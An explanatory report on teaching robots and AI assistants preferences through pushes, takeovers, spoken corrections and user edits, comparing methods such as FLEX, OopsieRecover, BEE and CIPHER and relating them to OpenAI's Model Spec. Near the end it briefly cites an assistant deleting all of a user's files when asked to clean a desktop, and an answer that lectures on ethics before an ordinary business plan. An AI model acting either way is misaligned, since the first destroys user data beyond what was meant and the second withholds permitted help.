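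However, the researchers wrote these sentences themselves, and the robot only replayed the nudge. In a simulated microwave task, replaying it on every attempt would have fixed five of nine failures but caused eight of 41 successful attempts to fail. The method also couldn't help a robot that was reaching for the wrong bowl, because Kwon and colleagues had reduced each sentence to a direction, a size and a time, which left no way to say "the other bowl". More than 70% of the instructions that their simulated robots failed on involved a wrong target or an incomplete plan, so most failures needed corrections that this system couldn't express.

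### Changing the list of features

Speech should have its biggest advantage over a push for naming things. A robot without a feature for distance from the laptop can't learn one from ordinary pushes, but the owner could add it with a single sentence, as long as the robot can find a laptop in its camera images and measure the distance.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method for this called FLEX. After each typed correction, a language model decides whether the robot needs a new feature, whether an existing one should cover more objects, and whether any are irrelevant. It writes the code that measures each new feature. Demonstrations then set the weights. The researchers give this example of a robot carrying coffee:

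| Correction | Change to the robot's features |
|---|---|
| "Go near the bowl" (the person wrongly thinks the bowl matters) | Adds closeness to the bowl |
| "Don't spill on my laptop" | Adds distance from the laptop |
| "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Removes the bowl |
| "Don't spill on my phone too" | Replaces the laptop with all electronic devices |

The third correction would be awkward to make by hand. To show that the bowl didn't matter, the owner would have to let the cup pass it at various distances and hope the robot detected the lack of a pattern.

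The last change relies on her reason. She mentioned only a laptop and a phone, but "don't spill" suggests she is worried about liquid damaging electronics, so the language model can extend the rule to a calculator. This will sometimes be wrong, since she may have an old calculator she wouldn't mind ruining. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX works well for preferences most people share but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. An owner with unusual wishes would have to spell out more of them, because the model would otherwise guess based on what other people want.

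In a simulated grid world, the researchers tried seven combinations of missing, irrelevant and overly narrow features. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. When the language model rewrote the whole list in one go, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, so breaking the job into separate questions made the results more reliable.

Twelve people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then typed corrections to a simulated robot arm. Each worked through a sequence of five corrections with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than a method that could only add features, both for understanding what they wanted and for leaving other parts of the task alone. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the right preferences by the end of the sequence.

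So people without robotics training can probably write corrections that a robot can use, though the researchers don't report the novices' results separately. The researchers also chose the preferences and showed everyone the correct path, as in most of the pushing studies. Experts gave the demonstrations, so nobody had to supply both the words and the movement that set the weights.

FLEX is designed to ignore amounts. If the owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it registers the laptop and discards "even further", because it takes the weights only from demonstrations. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but it assumes that people can't say how much something matters.

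### "Faster" and "farther from the stove"

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had people describe how a robot's movement should change. The robot first learned from pairs of recorded trajectories, each pair with a sentence describing the difference, such as "move faster". A neural network mapped each trajectory to a point in an abstract space and each sentence to an arrow. After training, the arrow for "move faster" pointed from slower trajectories towards faster ones.

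When someone watches the robot and says "move farther from the stove", the robot represents the correction as a vector and adds it to the trajectory she has just seen. This gives it an imagined trajectory that she should like better, and it looks for a reward function that scores this trajectory higher than the original.

The robot also learns from what she could have said but didn't. Suppose moving away from the stove would raise her score by 2, and speeding up would raise it by 0.5. If she could mention only these two, the noisily rational model gives her an 82% chance of mentioning the stove. If she does, that suggests the stove matters more to her than speed at that moment.

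Ten people used the method to teach a real robot arm to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. They also taught it without comments, by repeatedly choosing the better of two trajectories. Ratings averaged 23.9% higher with comments, and each comment took 11.3% less time than a choice, even with typing included. Nine people found comments time-efficient, compared with one for choices. But more people found choices convenient (eight, compared with six for comments), perhaps because clicking is easier than thinking of something to say.

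The researchers told everyone to avoid the pan but let them decide how fast the robot should move, so this is one of the few experiments in this report in which people taught a robot a preference they had chosen themselves. In the experiments by Bajcsy and colleagues, people couldn't teach speed by pushing the robot's arm.

The method doesn't handle amounts well. Training keeps all the arrows to about the same length, so "slower" and "much slower" should change the robot's behaviour by similar amounts. The owner can get around this by repeating "slower". The robot also can't respond to comments about objects that weren't in its training data, such as a candle.

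### A takeover with a reason

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, ask for both kinds of evidence. When the robot is about to do something wrong, the person takes over the controls, fixes the problem and says why she stepped in. Their system, OopsieRecover, turns this into a rule with a condition, which says when the rule applies, and a cost, which measures how badly the robot is breaking it:

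total cost = condition × (cost of breaking the rule + λ × cost of neglecting the task)

The condition is either 0 or 1, so the rule has no effect when it doesn't apply. The second cost stops the robot from abandoning the task to obey the rule, and λ sets the weight of that cost.

Suppose the robot is lowering a cup next to the owner's laptop. She takes over, moves the cup away and says, "Keep clear of the laptop when you put the cup down." A vision-language model identifies the cup, the laptop and the table in the camera images, and the system tracks each as a set of points in three dimensions. The model then uses her sentence and the objects' movements to write a short program. When the cup is less than 20 cm above the table, the program gives a penalty equal to the number of centimetres by which the cup falls short of being 30 cm from the laptop.

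| | Distance from the laptop | Cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the takeover | 24, 20, 16 and 12 cm | 6, 10, 14 and 18 | 12 |
| During the takeover | 18, 22 and 26 cm | 12, 8 and 4 | 8 |

The program is only a guess at what she meant, so the system checks it against the recording. The average cost before the takeover must be higher than the average during it and, if the robot carries on after she hands back control, higher than the average afterwards too. Here the average is 12 before the takeover and 8 during it, so the rule passes. If the model had wrongly penalised the cup for being high above the table, the rule would probably have failed, because she lifted the cup to move it away. The model would then have revised the condition, the cost or both, and tried again.

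The system also needs a threshold for acting on the rule. It uses the lowest cost recorded in the period just before the takeover. In this example, that cost is 6, which corresponds to a distance of 24 cm. If the person has stepped in several times for the same reason, the system uses the lowest cost across all those recordings.

A second check requires the cost to rise above this threshold at some point before each takeover. It almost always passes, because the threshold is the lowest cost from the same stretch. It fails mainly when the condition never applied or the cost never changed. The main test is therefore the comparison between the robot's movement and the person's.

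Once the rule has passed, the robot can use it in another room. The vision-language model finds the new cup and laptop, and the system calculates the cost as the robot works. If the cost goes above 6, the robot's usual vision-language-action model proposes several possible next movements. The system predicts where each would take the cup and picks the one with the lowest total cost, counting earlier problems more heavily than later ones. The vision-language-action model never changes, so the robot can avoid the laptop only if one of the proposed movements does.

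### Why the reason works in a new room

With OopsieRecover, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages in three real tasks, which included loading a coffee pod and putting an item on a shelf, after only three to six corrections per task. It was compared with the unmodified robot and a robot trained to imitate the takeovers, and the better of these completed 35.1%. OopsieRecover clearly outperformed both methods in the original layouts and in new scenes. When the researchers only moved the objects around in the same scene, its advantage over the unmodified robot was not statistically reliable.

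In a simulated task with a coffee mug, OopsieRecover reached 84% success after eight corrections, on 25 layouts it hadn't seen before. The imitating robot reached only 28%, but the paper is inconsistent about how many corrections it had received. According to the text, it was the same number as OopsieRecover, but according to the figure's caption, it was three times as many. Bahety and colleagues gave the imitating robot corrections in batches of ten and tested it after 10, 20 and 30, so it had received at least ten, more than OopsieRecover needed to reach 84%. The caption best fits the test after 30, because OopsieRecover had received ten corrections by the end of its single-correction rounds.

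A recorded movement depends on where the objects were when it was made. If the laptop was on the left and the owner moved the cup to the right, copying that movement in a room where the laptop is on the right would bring the cup closer to it. From thousands of takeovers in different rooms, a robot could work out what they had in common, but from eight it mostly learns the individual movements. "Keep clear of the laptop" describes a relationship between two objects, which the robot can measure wherever they are.

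Commenting on a robot's mistake isn't enough if the comment is converted back into a movement. Bahety and colleagues also tested OLAF, which receives comments as well as takeovers, and it generally did worse than plain imitation. OLAF uses the comment to choose a better action for the moment when the robot went wrong, so the robot is retrained on "move right" rather than "keep clear of the laptop".

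A robot can also learn a relationship from pushes, as Losey and colleagues' robot did when it learned to avoid obstacles, but only if it already has the right feature. With the owner's sentence, OopsieRecover can build the feature on the spot and identify which of the many things that changed during the takeover mattered. The experiments don't show whether a robot that learned weights from the same takeovers would have done as well, because the researchers compared OopsieRecover only with robots that copied movements, used no corrections or worked from a description of the task.

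Some of the advantage in simulation may also have come from planning ahead. OopsieRecover used the simulator's own physics to predict collisions perfectly before choosing a movement, while the imitating robot acted without predicting the result. On the real arm, OopsieRecover had to use a rougher prediction based on what the robot was holding, so the 61.0% from those tests is a better guide to what the method can do in a kitchen.

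In a narrower test, the researchers corrected the robot once, with one takeover and one sentence, for nearly hitting the steam handle of a coffee machine. They then steered it towards the handle in ten new scenes. The resulting rule triggered and the robot avoided the handle every time. One correction was enough for a rule about a single object, at least when the researchers set up the same mistake on purpose.

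### What the takeover adds to the sentence

The owner didn't say how close is too close. The recording gives the robot some evidence, because it shows where the cup was when she objected, but the threshold also depends on how far back the system looks. If it looked a little further back, to when the cup was 30 cm away and already low, the lowest cost would be 0 and the robot would react to the slightest breach of the rule. If she had been looking at her phone and grabbed the controls late, the recording might start at 15 cm, and the robot would let the next cup get that close before reacting.

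The threshold comes entirely from what the robot was doing before she took over, so it would have been the same if she had shouted "Stop, keep clear of the laptop!" at that moment instead. Her movement does help the system check the rule, and it may help the model write a sensible one. But the system doesn't treat the distance at which she left the cup, 26 cm, as the right one. The robot will still prefer 30 cm because that is the number in the program. A system that uses corrections to make a robot more precise has to take more account of where the person's hand ends up.

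Bahety and colleagues didn't test the stated reason without the takeover. The closest comparison was a method that wrote its own costs from a description of the task, and it did poorly. That result is weak evidence about how well the reason would work alone, because a task description covers where to put the mug but not the fact that the robot keeps hitting the steam handle. They also didn't test OopsieRecover with takeovers and no reasons, which would have shown how much a vision-language model can work out by watching.

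These gaps would be fairly easy to fill with the same robot. One version could receive only the sentence, and the language model would guess the threshold. Another could receive the sentence and the moment the person said "stop", and a third could receive only the takeover, with no speech. Chen and colleagues' robot reused spoken corrections without any takeovers, so the sentence alone would probably be enough for a rule such as keeping a cup upright, where the right amount is obvious. It would probably do worse with distance from a laptop, because people differ in how close they will let a cup of coffee get.

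## Corrections finer than the instruction

People mostly agree on where a phone charger should go. If someone says "plug in the charger", a modern vision-language-action model can usually find the charger, pick it up and carry it to the socket, but it may then miss by a few millimetres. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that struggle in "the last millimeter", where they slow down, back off and try again. One of the tasks is driving a 3 mm screw with an electric screwdriver. Its tip is 10 cm from the robot's grip, so turning the wrist one degree too far moves the tip by about 1.7 mm, more than half the width of the screw.

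A more detailed instruction wouldn't help much. The operator could say "two millimetres to the left", but the robot holds the charger slightly differently each time, so the next attempt would need a different sentence. It's quicker for her to take over the controls and guide the plug in herself.

### Why copying a takeover is a poor use of it

A vision-language-action model plans a short stretch of movement at a time. The one Xu and colleagues used produces one second of movement as 50 small steps, and the robot carries out perhaps 20 of them before planning again. When an operator takes over, her commands replace these steps until she hands back control. The simplest way to learn from her correction is to add the recording to the training data and train the robot to copy it, a method known as DAgger.

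Training a robot to copy takeovers fixes a weakness of demonstrations. The robotics company Physical Intelligence explains in *π∗0.6* (2025) that a robot trained only on demonstrations makes a small mistake, ends up in a situation the demonstrations never covered, and then makes a bigger mistake. A takeover shows the robot how to recover from a mistake it actually makes.

But operators don't move perfectly either. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 recordings of people steering a robot to hang up a decorative knot. People moved similarly when picking up the knot, but their movements varied a lot in the stages that needed the most precision. A robot that copies them learns that inconsistency in those same stages.

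Copying also ties the robot to the operator's speed. Xu and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and favours movements that lead to success. Both methods succeeded about equally often at plugging in an Ethernet cable, but practice made the robot much faster. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives a median of 66 steps (about 1.3 seconds) for the robot that had practised and 146 steps (about 2.9 seconds) for people steering it. The robot had learned to press the connector against the port and wiggle it, which nobody had done in the demonstrations.

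### How BEE treats each direction of movement

Thousands of failed practice attempts are impractical on a real robot. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a system from the robotics company AgiBot, uses takeovers to decide where the robot should explore during practice. It keeps a vision-language-action model fixed and trains a small network to adjust the movements the model proposes.

Whenever an operator takes over, BEE stores her movement together with the one the robot was about to make. A separate network learns to predict the difference between them. For each direction of movement, it predicts the average correction and how much corrections vary around that average. Adding the average correction to the robot's proposal gives the movement a person would probably have made. BEE then measures how far any other movement is from that one:

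distance = average, over all directions, of (difference from the predicted human movement ÷ spread of the corrections)²

Suppose the robot is bringing a plug towards a socket at 20 mm per second, 3 mm too far to the right. In situations like this, the operator has nearly always moved the plug 3 mm to the left, with a spread of 0.5 mm. She has also sped it up by an average of 5 mm per second, but with a spread of 10 mm per second, because she only sometimes hurried. The researchers set the limit on distance at 0.3 for their charging task.

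| Movement | Sideways error | Speed | Distance | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's proposal | 3 mm | 20 mm/s | 18.1 | No |
| Predicted human movement | 0 mm | 25 mm/s | 0 | Yes |
| Slightly misaligned | 1 mm | 25 mm/s | 2 | No |
| Aligned but faster | 0 mm | 32 mm/s | 0.25 | Yes |

Within the limit, the robot picks the movement it predicts will work best, with a mild penalty for departing from its original proposal. The limit allows practice to raise the insertion speed to nearly 33 mm per second, if faster insertion works better, but to shift the plug sideways by only about 0.4 mm. BEE enforces the limit with a penalty that grows in situations where the robot keeps exceeding it, and the robot still exceeded it some of the time throughout training.

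The method of Zhao, Jin and colleagues also gives the robot more freedom where people are inconsistent, but it sets a single limit for everything at each moment, so if the operator were indifferent to speed, the robot would control alignment less tightly too.

In the real charging task, unlike the plug example, BEE controlled the arm through its seven joints. Corrections to the most variable joint were spread about three times as widely as those to the steadiest. No single joint corresponds to "sideways", so an operator could keep the plug in line while variations in two joints cancelled each other out. BEE treats each joint separately, so it would count both joints' corrections as inconsistent.

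### Four tasks and a small budget

Zhao, Yan and colleagues tested BEE on plugging in a phone charger, hanging a snack packet on a rack by the hole in its packaging, laying a cloth over a frame and, in simulation, putting a bowl on a plate. They compared it with two other ways of improving the same model. RL Token, from Xu and colleagues, also learns from takeovers and practice. DSRL steers the model by choosing the random numbers from which it generates a movement, and does not use takeovers.

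| Success rate | Charger | Snack packet | Cloth | Bowl (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RL Token | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

Each figure for a task comes from 60 trials. For the charger and the cloth, the trials covered only the final, precise stage.

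Every method got only 90 attempts at each real task. With about three times as much practice, RL Token reached 96.7% on the charger. Xu and colleagues had used 400 to 1,000 attempts per task in their experiments, and AgiBot's researchers had to rebuild the method because no public code existed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that BEE learns more from a few corrections, but weaker evidence that it would still be better after more practice. The gap on the snack packet is so large that more practice might not close it, but the researchers don't report testing this.

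BEE also needed less help on the real tasks. While it learned to hang the snack packet, operators controlled the robot 17.0% of the time, compared with 62.1% for RL Token. The cloth task was harder, and operators still controlled the robot for 65.3% of BEE's training.

When AgiBot's researchers trained the original model to copy the takeovers on the charging task, its success rate fell from 90% to 63.3%. They tried copying on only this one task, and the Ethernet result suggests that it isn't always so harmful.

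A version of BEE with one limit for all directions, instead of a separate limit for each, did just as well on the charger, where there was little room to improve, but far worse on the snack packet. The evidence for separate limits therefore comes mostly from the snack packet task. A version that trained directly on the raw corrections also did much worse on that task.

### Demonstrations, takeovers and practice in π∗0.6

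In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π∗0.6, a model that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. *π∗0.6*, a paper by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues for the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, describes the model's training method, Recap. Demonstrations teach the robot the basic task, takeovers show it how to recover from large mistakes, and practice improves the rest.

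To learn from a mixture of good and bad attempts, the robot has to work out which parts of each attempt helped. A separate network looks at the camera images and estimates how many steps remain until the task is finished. Each stretch of movement then gets a score, called its advantage:

advantage = expected steps left before − expected steps left after − steps taken

Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 1,000 steps. If it predicts 900 after the next 50 steps, the robot is 50 steps ahead of schedule and the advantage is 50. If the robot instead crumples the shirt in those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250. Recap labels each stretch positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, then trains the model on all the stretches with their labels. When the robot is working, the model is always given the positive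 label, so it produces the kind of movement that received that label in training.

Recap labels every takeover as positive without applying this test, however clumsy the takeover was. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best possible movement and that taking over can disrupt the task. BEE would treat the same takeover as evidence about where a good movement probably lies.

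π∗0.6 completed more than twice as many espressos and difficult laundry items per hour as a version that had learned only from demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the difficult laundry. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours.

It is unknown how much of this came from takeovers. Amin and colleagues got worse results when they removed the robot's own practice and kept the demonstrations and takeovers, but they didn't run the reverse test. The test they ran used T-shirts and shorts, and they say elsewhere that they improved T-shirt folding without human corrections, so it's unclear how many takeovers the reduced version had to learn from. In that T-shirt experiment, practice alone raised the number of shirts folded per hour by 50% over two rounds.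 For box assembly, each round combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 that included takeovers, and nobody separated their effects. They say that the relative value of takeovers and practice depends on the task, and that using both generally works best.

### Skill and preference

Most of these corrections make the robot better at achieving a goal that everyone has already agreed on, but the corrections to the coffee cup gave it information about the goal itself. A robot with perfect control of its arm would never need help with the charger, because "plug in the charger" fully describes what the owner wants. It would still need to learn how far from the laptop she likes her coffee.

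So BEE's success where an instruction alone fails isn't evidence that people have preferences they can't put into words. The operator may well be unable to explain how she eases a plug into a socket, much as Polanyi's cyclists couldn't explain how they balance. But this is tacit knowledge of a method, and she would presumably be happy for the robot to use a different one. Nobody objected when the robot started wiggling the Ethernet connector. In most of these tasks, an operator also pressed a button to tell the robot whether it had succeeded, and a button press gives no more detail about the goal than the word "done".

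The distinction is harder to draw when a task can be done more or less well. Suppose the robot folds a shirt loosely and the owner takes over to pull the sleeves tight. The robot may have tried to make a tight fold and failed, so she is making up for its lack of skill. Or it may have made the fold it learned from other people's demonstrations, and she wants a tighter fold than they did. The recording could look the same in both cases.

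In the experiments, the researchers settled these questions in advance. For π∗0.6, human raters judged things like the quality of the fold and where the robot put the shirt, and the researchers combined their answers into a single verdict of success or failure. In one test, a T-shirt counted as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up, and after two rounds of training the robot managed this 97% of the time. A household that likes collars facing down would need a different definition of success rather than a more skilful robot. Recap also penalises every extra step, because its designers had already decided that faster is better, though an owner might prefer to wait longer for a neater pile.

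BEE's cloth task involves a similar choice. The researchers counted the cloth as aligned once its overlap with the target exceeded 85% of the total area the two covered. Someone laying a tablecloth for a wedding might want 95%.

### Can consistency show what someone cares about?

BEE's predictions suggest a way to find such preferences. If the owner always corrects the cup's distance from the laptop to within a centimetre but lets its speed vary, perhaps she cares about distance but not speed. From repeated corrections, the robot could learn how much deviation from her preferred value she tolerates, which it can't learn from a single push.

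*Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations* (2017) applies this idea in robotics, using variation between demonstrations to work out which of several competing aims a robot should put first. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning to score how well a robot performs a task. From 30 successful demonstrations, their method finds the directions in which objects hardly vary relative to each other, such as the alignment of a peg with its hole. It then gives new attempts lower scores for deviating in those directions. The scores agreed well with people's judgments of how well robots had done, with a correlation of 0.81 over all attempts and 0.61 among the successful ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

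That second figure is encouraging because it suggests that consistency carries information about how people want a task done, beyond whether it works. But scripts produced the demonstrations in simulation, and the researchers deliberately varied the free movements while keeping the critical ones intact, so the method recovered a pattern they had put there. Human corrections are much messier and can vary for reasons other than indifference.

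| Why corrections vary | Example | What should make them more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't mind | Any approach speed is fine | Nothing, unless she is told to be consistent |
| The movement is difficult | Her hand shakes as she lines up the plug | A steadier controller or more practice |
| She isn't paying attention | She is too busy watching the cup, as in Merker and colleagues' example | A reminder to watch the laptop |

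In the recordings of people hanging a knot, movements varied most where precision mattered most, so variation doesn't always mean indifference. Confusing the two may do little harm when teaching a skill. BEE loosens its limit whether the operator doesn't care about alignment or can't manage it, but practice can then find the right alignment because the plug either goes in or it doesn't. With a preference, there may be no such check. A cup that passes too close to the laptop still reaches the table, so a robot that mistook a shaky hand for indifference could keep carrying the cup too close.

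Consistent corrections can also mislead. An operator might always approach a socket from the left because her controller makes that easier. If the robot makes the same error every time, her corrections will look alike whether or not she is fussy about the result. BEE's predictions are also less reliable where corrections are rare, and people rarely correct something the robot already does to their liking. A person's strongest preference might therefore produce hardly any corrections.

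Mixing several people's corrections makes this worse. Suppose one member of a household insists on 20 cm between the cup and the laptop, and another insists on 40. Each is consistent, but their combined corrections have a spread of 10 cm, so the robot would infer that distance doesn't matter much to either of them. Zhao, Yan and colleagues leave multiple operators for future work.

Asking operators what matters to them would clear up a lot of this. Bahety and colleagues observe that a movement alone leaves it unclear which property mattered, but an operator could easily say "keep it straight, but the speed doesn't matter". The operator's corrections would then only have to show how straight. AgiBot's researchers didn't ask their operators which directions they cared about, so nobody knows whether the steadiest joints in the charging task reflected something the operators wanted or just the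 easiest way to move the arm.

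## What corrections imply for preferences specified in writing

A robot's operator can combine speech with movement, but chatbot users mostly have only words. They type what they want, and the company behind the chatbot has already written down how it should behave in general. If people can convey something by pushing a robot that they would leave out of a sentence, chatbots might be missing something too. Comparing pushes with sentences requires a common measure.

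### Measuring a push and a sentence in bits

Jeon and colleagues call their framework reward-rational choice. In it, an act counts as a choice from a set of options even if nobody meant it as feedback. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that she would rather it stay still than do whatever it was about to do. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of a preference, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

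With one formula for every kind of feedback, a robot can calculate how much each is likely to narrow down the reward function:

information = average of log₂(probability of her choice given her real preference ÷ probability the robot gave that choice beforehand)

The information a robot gets from a correction can be measured in bits, and one bit halves the possibilities. Suppose the robot carries the cup 25 cm from the laptop, and the owner's preferred clearance is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 45 cm. Before she speaks, the robot gives a 50% probability to her saying "farther." If she wants more than 25 cm, she is certain to say it, which is twice the probability the robot gave, so the word provides 1 bit. If she picked the wrong word one time in ten, it would provide only about half a bit on average.

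Suppose she pushes the cup to where she wants it, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so about two-thirds of her pushes end within 2 cm of the right place. This leaves roughly as much uncertainty as an even spread over 8.3 cm. The push therefore narrows 40 cm to 8.3 cm, which gives log₂(40 ÷ 8.3), or about 2.3 bits, ignoring small effects at the ends of the range. Saying "32 centimetres" gives 5.3 bits if she knows the figure to the nearest centimetre. If she is guessing, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, it gives only about 1 bit, about the same as saying "farther".

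The robot may also need to know which object she is worried about. If there are eight equally likely objects on the table, naming one gives 3 bits. A push that moves the cup away from four of them and towards the other four gives 1 bit.

| What she does | Bits about distance | Bits about the object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "farther" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pushes without speaking | 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
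| Says "farther from the laptop" | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pushes and says "the laptop" | 2.3 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Says "32 centimetres from the laptop", knowing the figure | 5.3 | 3 | 8.3 |

Words can convey as much as a push, even if they are only "farther" and "closer", as long as the person can answer more than once. If the robot moves to the middle of the remaining range each time, three answers give 3 bits, which is more than one push gives. A second push adds only about half a bit, because averaging two noisy pushes doesn't halve the error.

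The totals depend on the robot's prior beliefs. If the laptop is the only object on the table, naming it adds no information. Bits also don't measure how much a mistake matters, and protecting the wrong object is probably worse than being off by 2 cm. Jeon and colleagues examined how much mistakes mattered in a simulation with small grid worlds. Demonstrations helped most at first, when the robot had little information, and comparisons helped more later, for fine-tuning. Their test didn't include corrections or instructions.

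The robot can also be wrong about which options the owner had. If it assumes she could have said "32 centimetres", it may take "farther" as a sign that she has no particular distance in mind, when she just doesn't think in centimetres. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot treat the kind of feedback she picks as a further choice it can learn from. An owner who hits the off switch when she could have nudged the arm presumably thought a nudge wasn't enough, though the switch may just have been closer.

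### From robots to written specifications

The argument for extending the robot results to AI systems that people instruct in writing goes roughly like this:

1. People have preferences that their instructions leave out.
2. Their corrections convey some of what is missing.
3. A system specified in writing gets the instructions but not the corrections.
4. So it will miss preferences that it could have learned from corrections.

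There is good evidence that people leave preferences out of instructions because they lack the words, self-knowledge or patience to state them, but not that any preference is impossible to put into a sentence. There is decent evidence that corrections supply some of what is missing, especially amounts, though researchers chose the preferences in nearly all of those experiments. The evidence is weakest that these findings about robots also apply to text.

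I think preferences about a chatbot's writing can be hard to put into words, even though the writing is itself language. Someone who dislikes a sentence can type the one she wants, while a robot's owner has to translate a movement into words. But a person can rewrite a stiff paragraph until it sounds like her and still have no idea what was wrong with the first version. Her rewrite shows what she wants without describing it, much as pushing a robot does.

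The objection also doesn't cover software agents that do things other than write. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Jeon and colleagues' reasoning about alternatives would help here, since anyone who wanted every file gone would probably have said so, but the assistant still couldn't use it to work out which old screenshots the user wanted to keep.

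A specification can also include examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec pairs short requests with an acceptable and an unacceptable answer, usually on a hard case. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the acceptable answer provides one, while the unacceptable answer starts with ethical questions about the business. In reward-rational choice, each pair of answers is a comparison between two options, so the Spec already contains comparisons as well as instructions.

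An example teaches a model almost nothing if the model would have given the right answer anyway. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, complains that many of the examples added to the spec in October 2026 have overdetermined answers and don't help with difficult cases. A correction is less likely to have this problem because it responds to something the system got wrong.

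Models also fill in much of what people leave unsaid. The language model in the car study chose plausible sizes for the changes when the driver mentioned none, and OpenAI says its models no longer need the Spec's old advice to show their work before answering a calculation. The more a model has already learned about what people usually want, the fewer bits anyone has to supply. But this learning is least useful where people differ. OpenAI similarly argues about values that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make.

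These systems do get some corrections. Companies train language models on people's choices between answers as well as on written principles, and users constantly reply with things like "shorter" or "no, I meant last year's figures". So the practical problem is usually how to combine a specification with other evidence.

Jeon and colleagues suggest one way of doing this, which is to treat a written reward function as evidence too. Their designer gives a robot arm equal weights for efficiency, distance from a person and distance from the table. These weights produce the right paths in two scenes, but so would many others, some of which lead to bad paths in new scenes. The robot therefore doesn't treat the designer's weights as final. After one improved path and one comparison between two paths, all the weights that still fit the evidence produce the right path in all four scenes. This is a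 worked illustration, not a test with real designers, but a company could read its own specification in a similar way, trusting it most in the situations its writers had in mind.

### Learning from edits to a draft

For a writing assistant, the closest thing to a physical push is a user's edit. Users edit a draft after it is finished, so editing is more like moving waypoints, as Jain and colleagues' users did, than pushing a moving arm. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a system that learns from such edits by putting the preferences behind them into words.

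After each edit, CIPHER prompts a language model to describe the preference that best explains the changes, such as "bullet points". It stores the description alongside a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and includes the result in its instructions for the next draft. If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. A model prompted to explain the lack of edits would infer that the user had no preferences, when the draft had satisfied them.

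Gao and colleagues tested this on summaries and emails, with 200 rounds of each. The user's preferences depended on where a document came from, which the system had to work out. They measured effort by counting the tokens (words or parts of words) the user had to insert, delete or replace. CIPHER required less editing than the methods they compared it with, and its descriptions were significantly similar to the true preferences.

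However, GPT-4 simulated the user, and the researchers had given it the preferences in writing. For Wikipedia pages, the preference was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", and for news articles it was a playful story for young children. Because every preference started as a phrase, the experiment couldn't have revealed one that can't be put into words. In the pushing studies, researchers at least showed people a motion and left them to reproduce it.

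Gao and colleagues conjecture that natural language can describe the preferences behind people's edits, and they say that users may not be fully aware of all their preferences. If both claims are right, people have trouble stating their preferences because they don't fully know them, and a system like CIPHER could supply a description that a user would recognise but couldn't have written. The user could then read the description and correct it if it was wrong, which nobody can do with a weight of 0.2 inside a robot.

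Some later work also relies only on language. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) has a language model rate how similar an inferred description is to the true one, from "not at all similar" to "extremely similar". If both descriptions leave out the same quality, the score can't reflect the omission.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) trains the model on edits instead. This could preserve a pattern nobody has named, but the user would have no description to check. Gao and colleagues had avoided fine-tuning partly because training a separate model for every user is expensive and because fine-tuning can invalidate the safety testing done before release.

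*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) uses both forms of evidence. One prompt gives the model its earlier summaries and the user's revisions. Another gives it a list of preferences that it inferred from the revisions, after a reminder to consider things like sentence length, imagery and punctuation. Comparing these prompts is a good way to look for preferences that are hard to put into words, provided the edits come from people with their own tastes. If people edit less when the model works from the raw revisions, the list is missing something. The missing preference may be hard to describe, or the model may just have written a poor list.

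### Where OpenAI's instructions run out

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), new guidance covers how to use past conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer.

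OpenAI evidently doesn't expect written rules to cover everything. Rules often fail to cover a situation because nobody foresaw it, which was also the difficulty with Jain and colleagues' unfamiliar kitchens. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says the Spec changes as OpenAI finds new cases that need specifying. This approach works only if people can describe the right behaviour once they have seen the case.

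The removal of the style rules is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have dropped them because people want different things, in which case each person could still state her own preference, or because no list of rules ever produced a good tone. Leaving style to context fits both explanations. Mowshowitz objects that the deleted guidance included "love humanity" and "be curious", which he doesn't consider matters of style.

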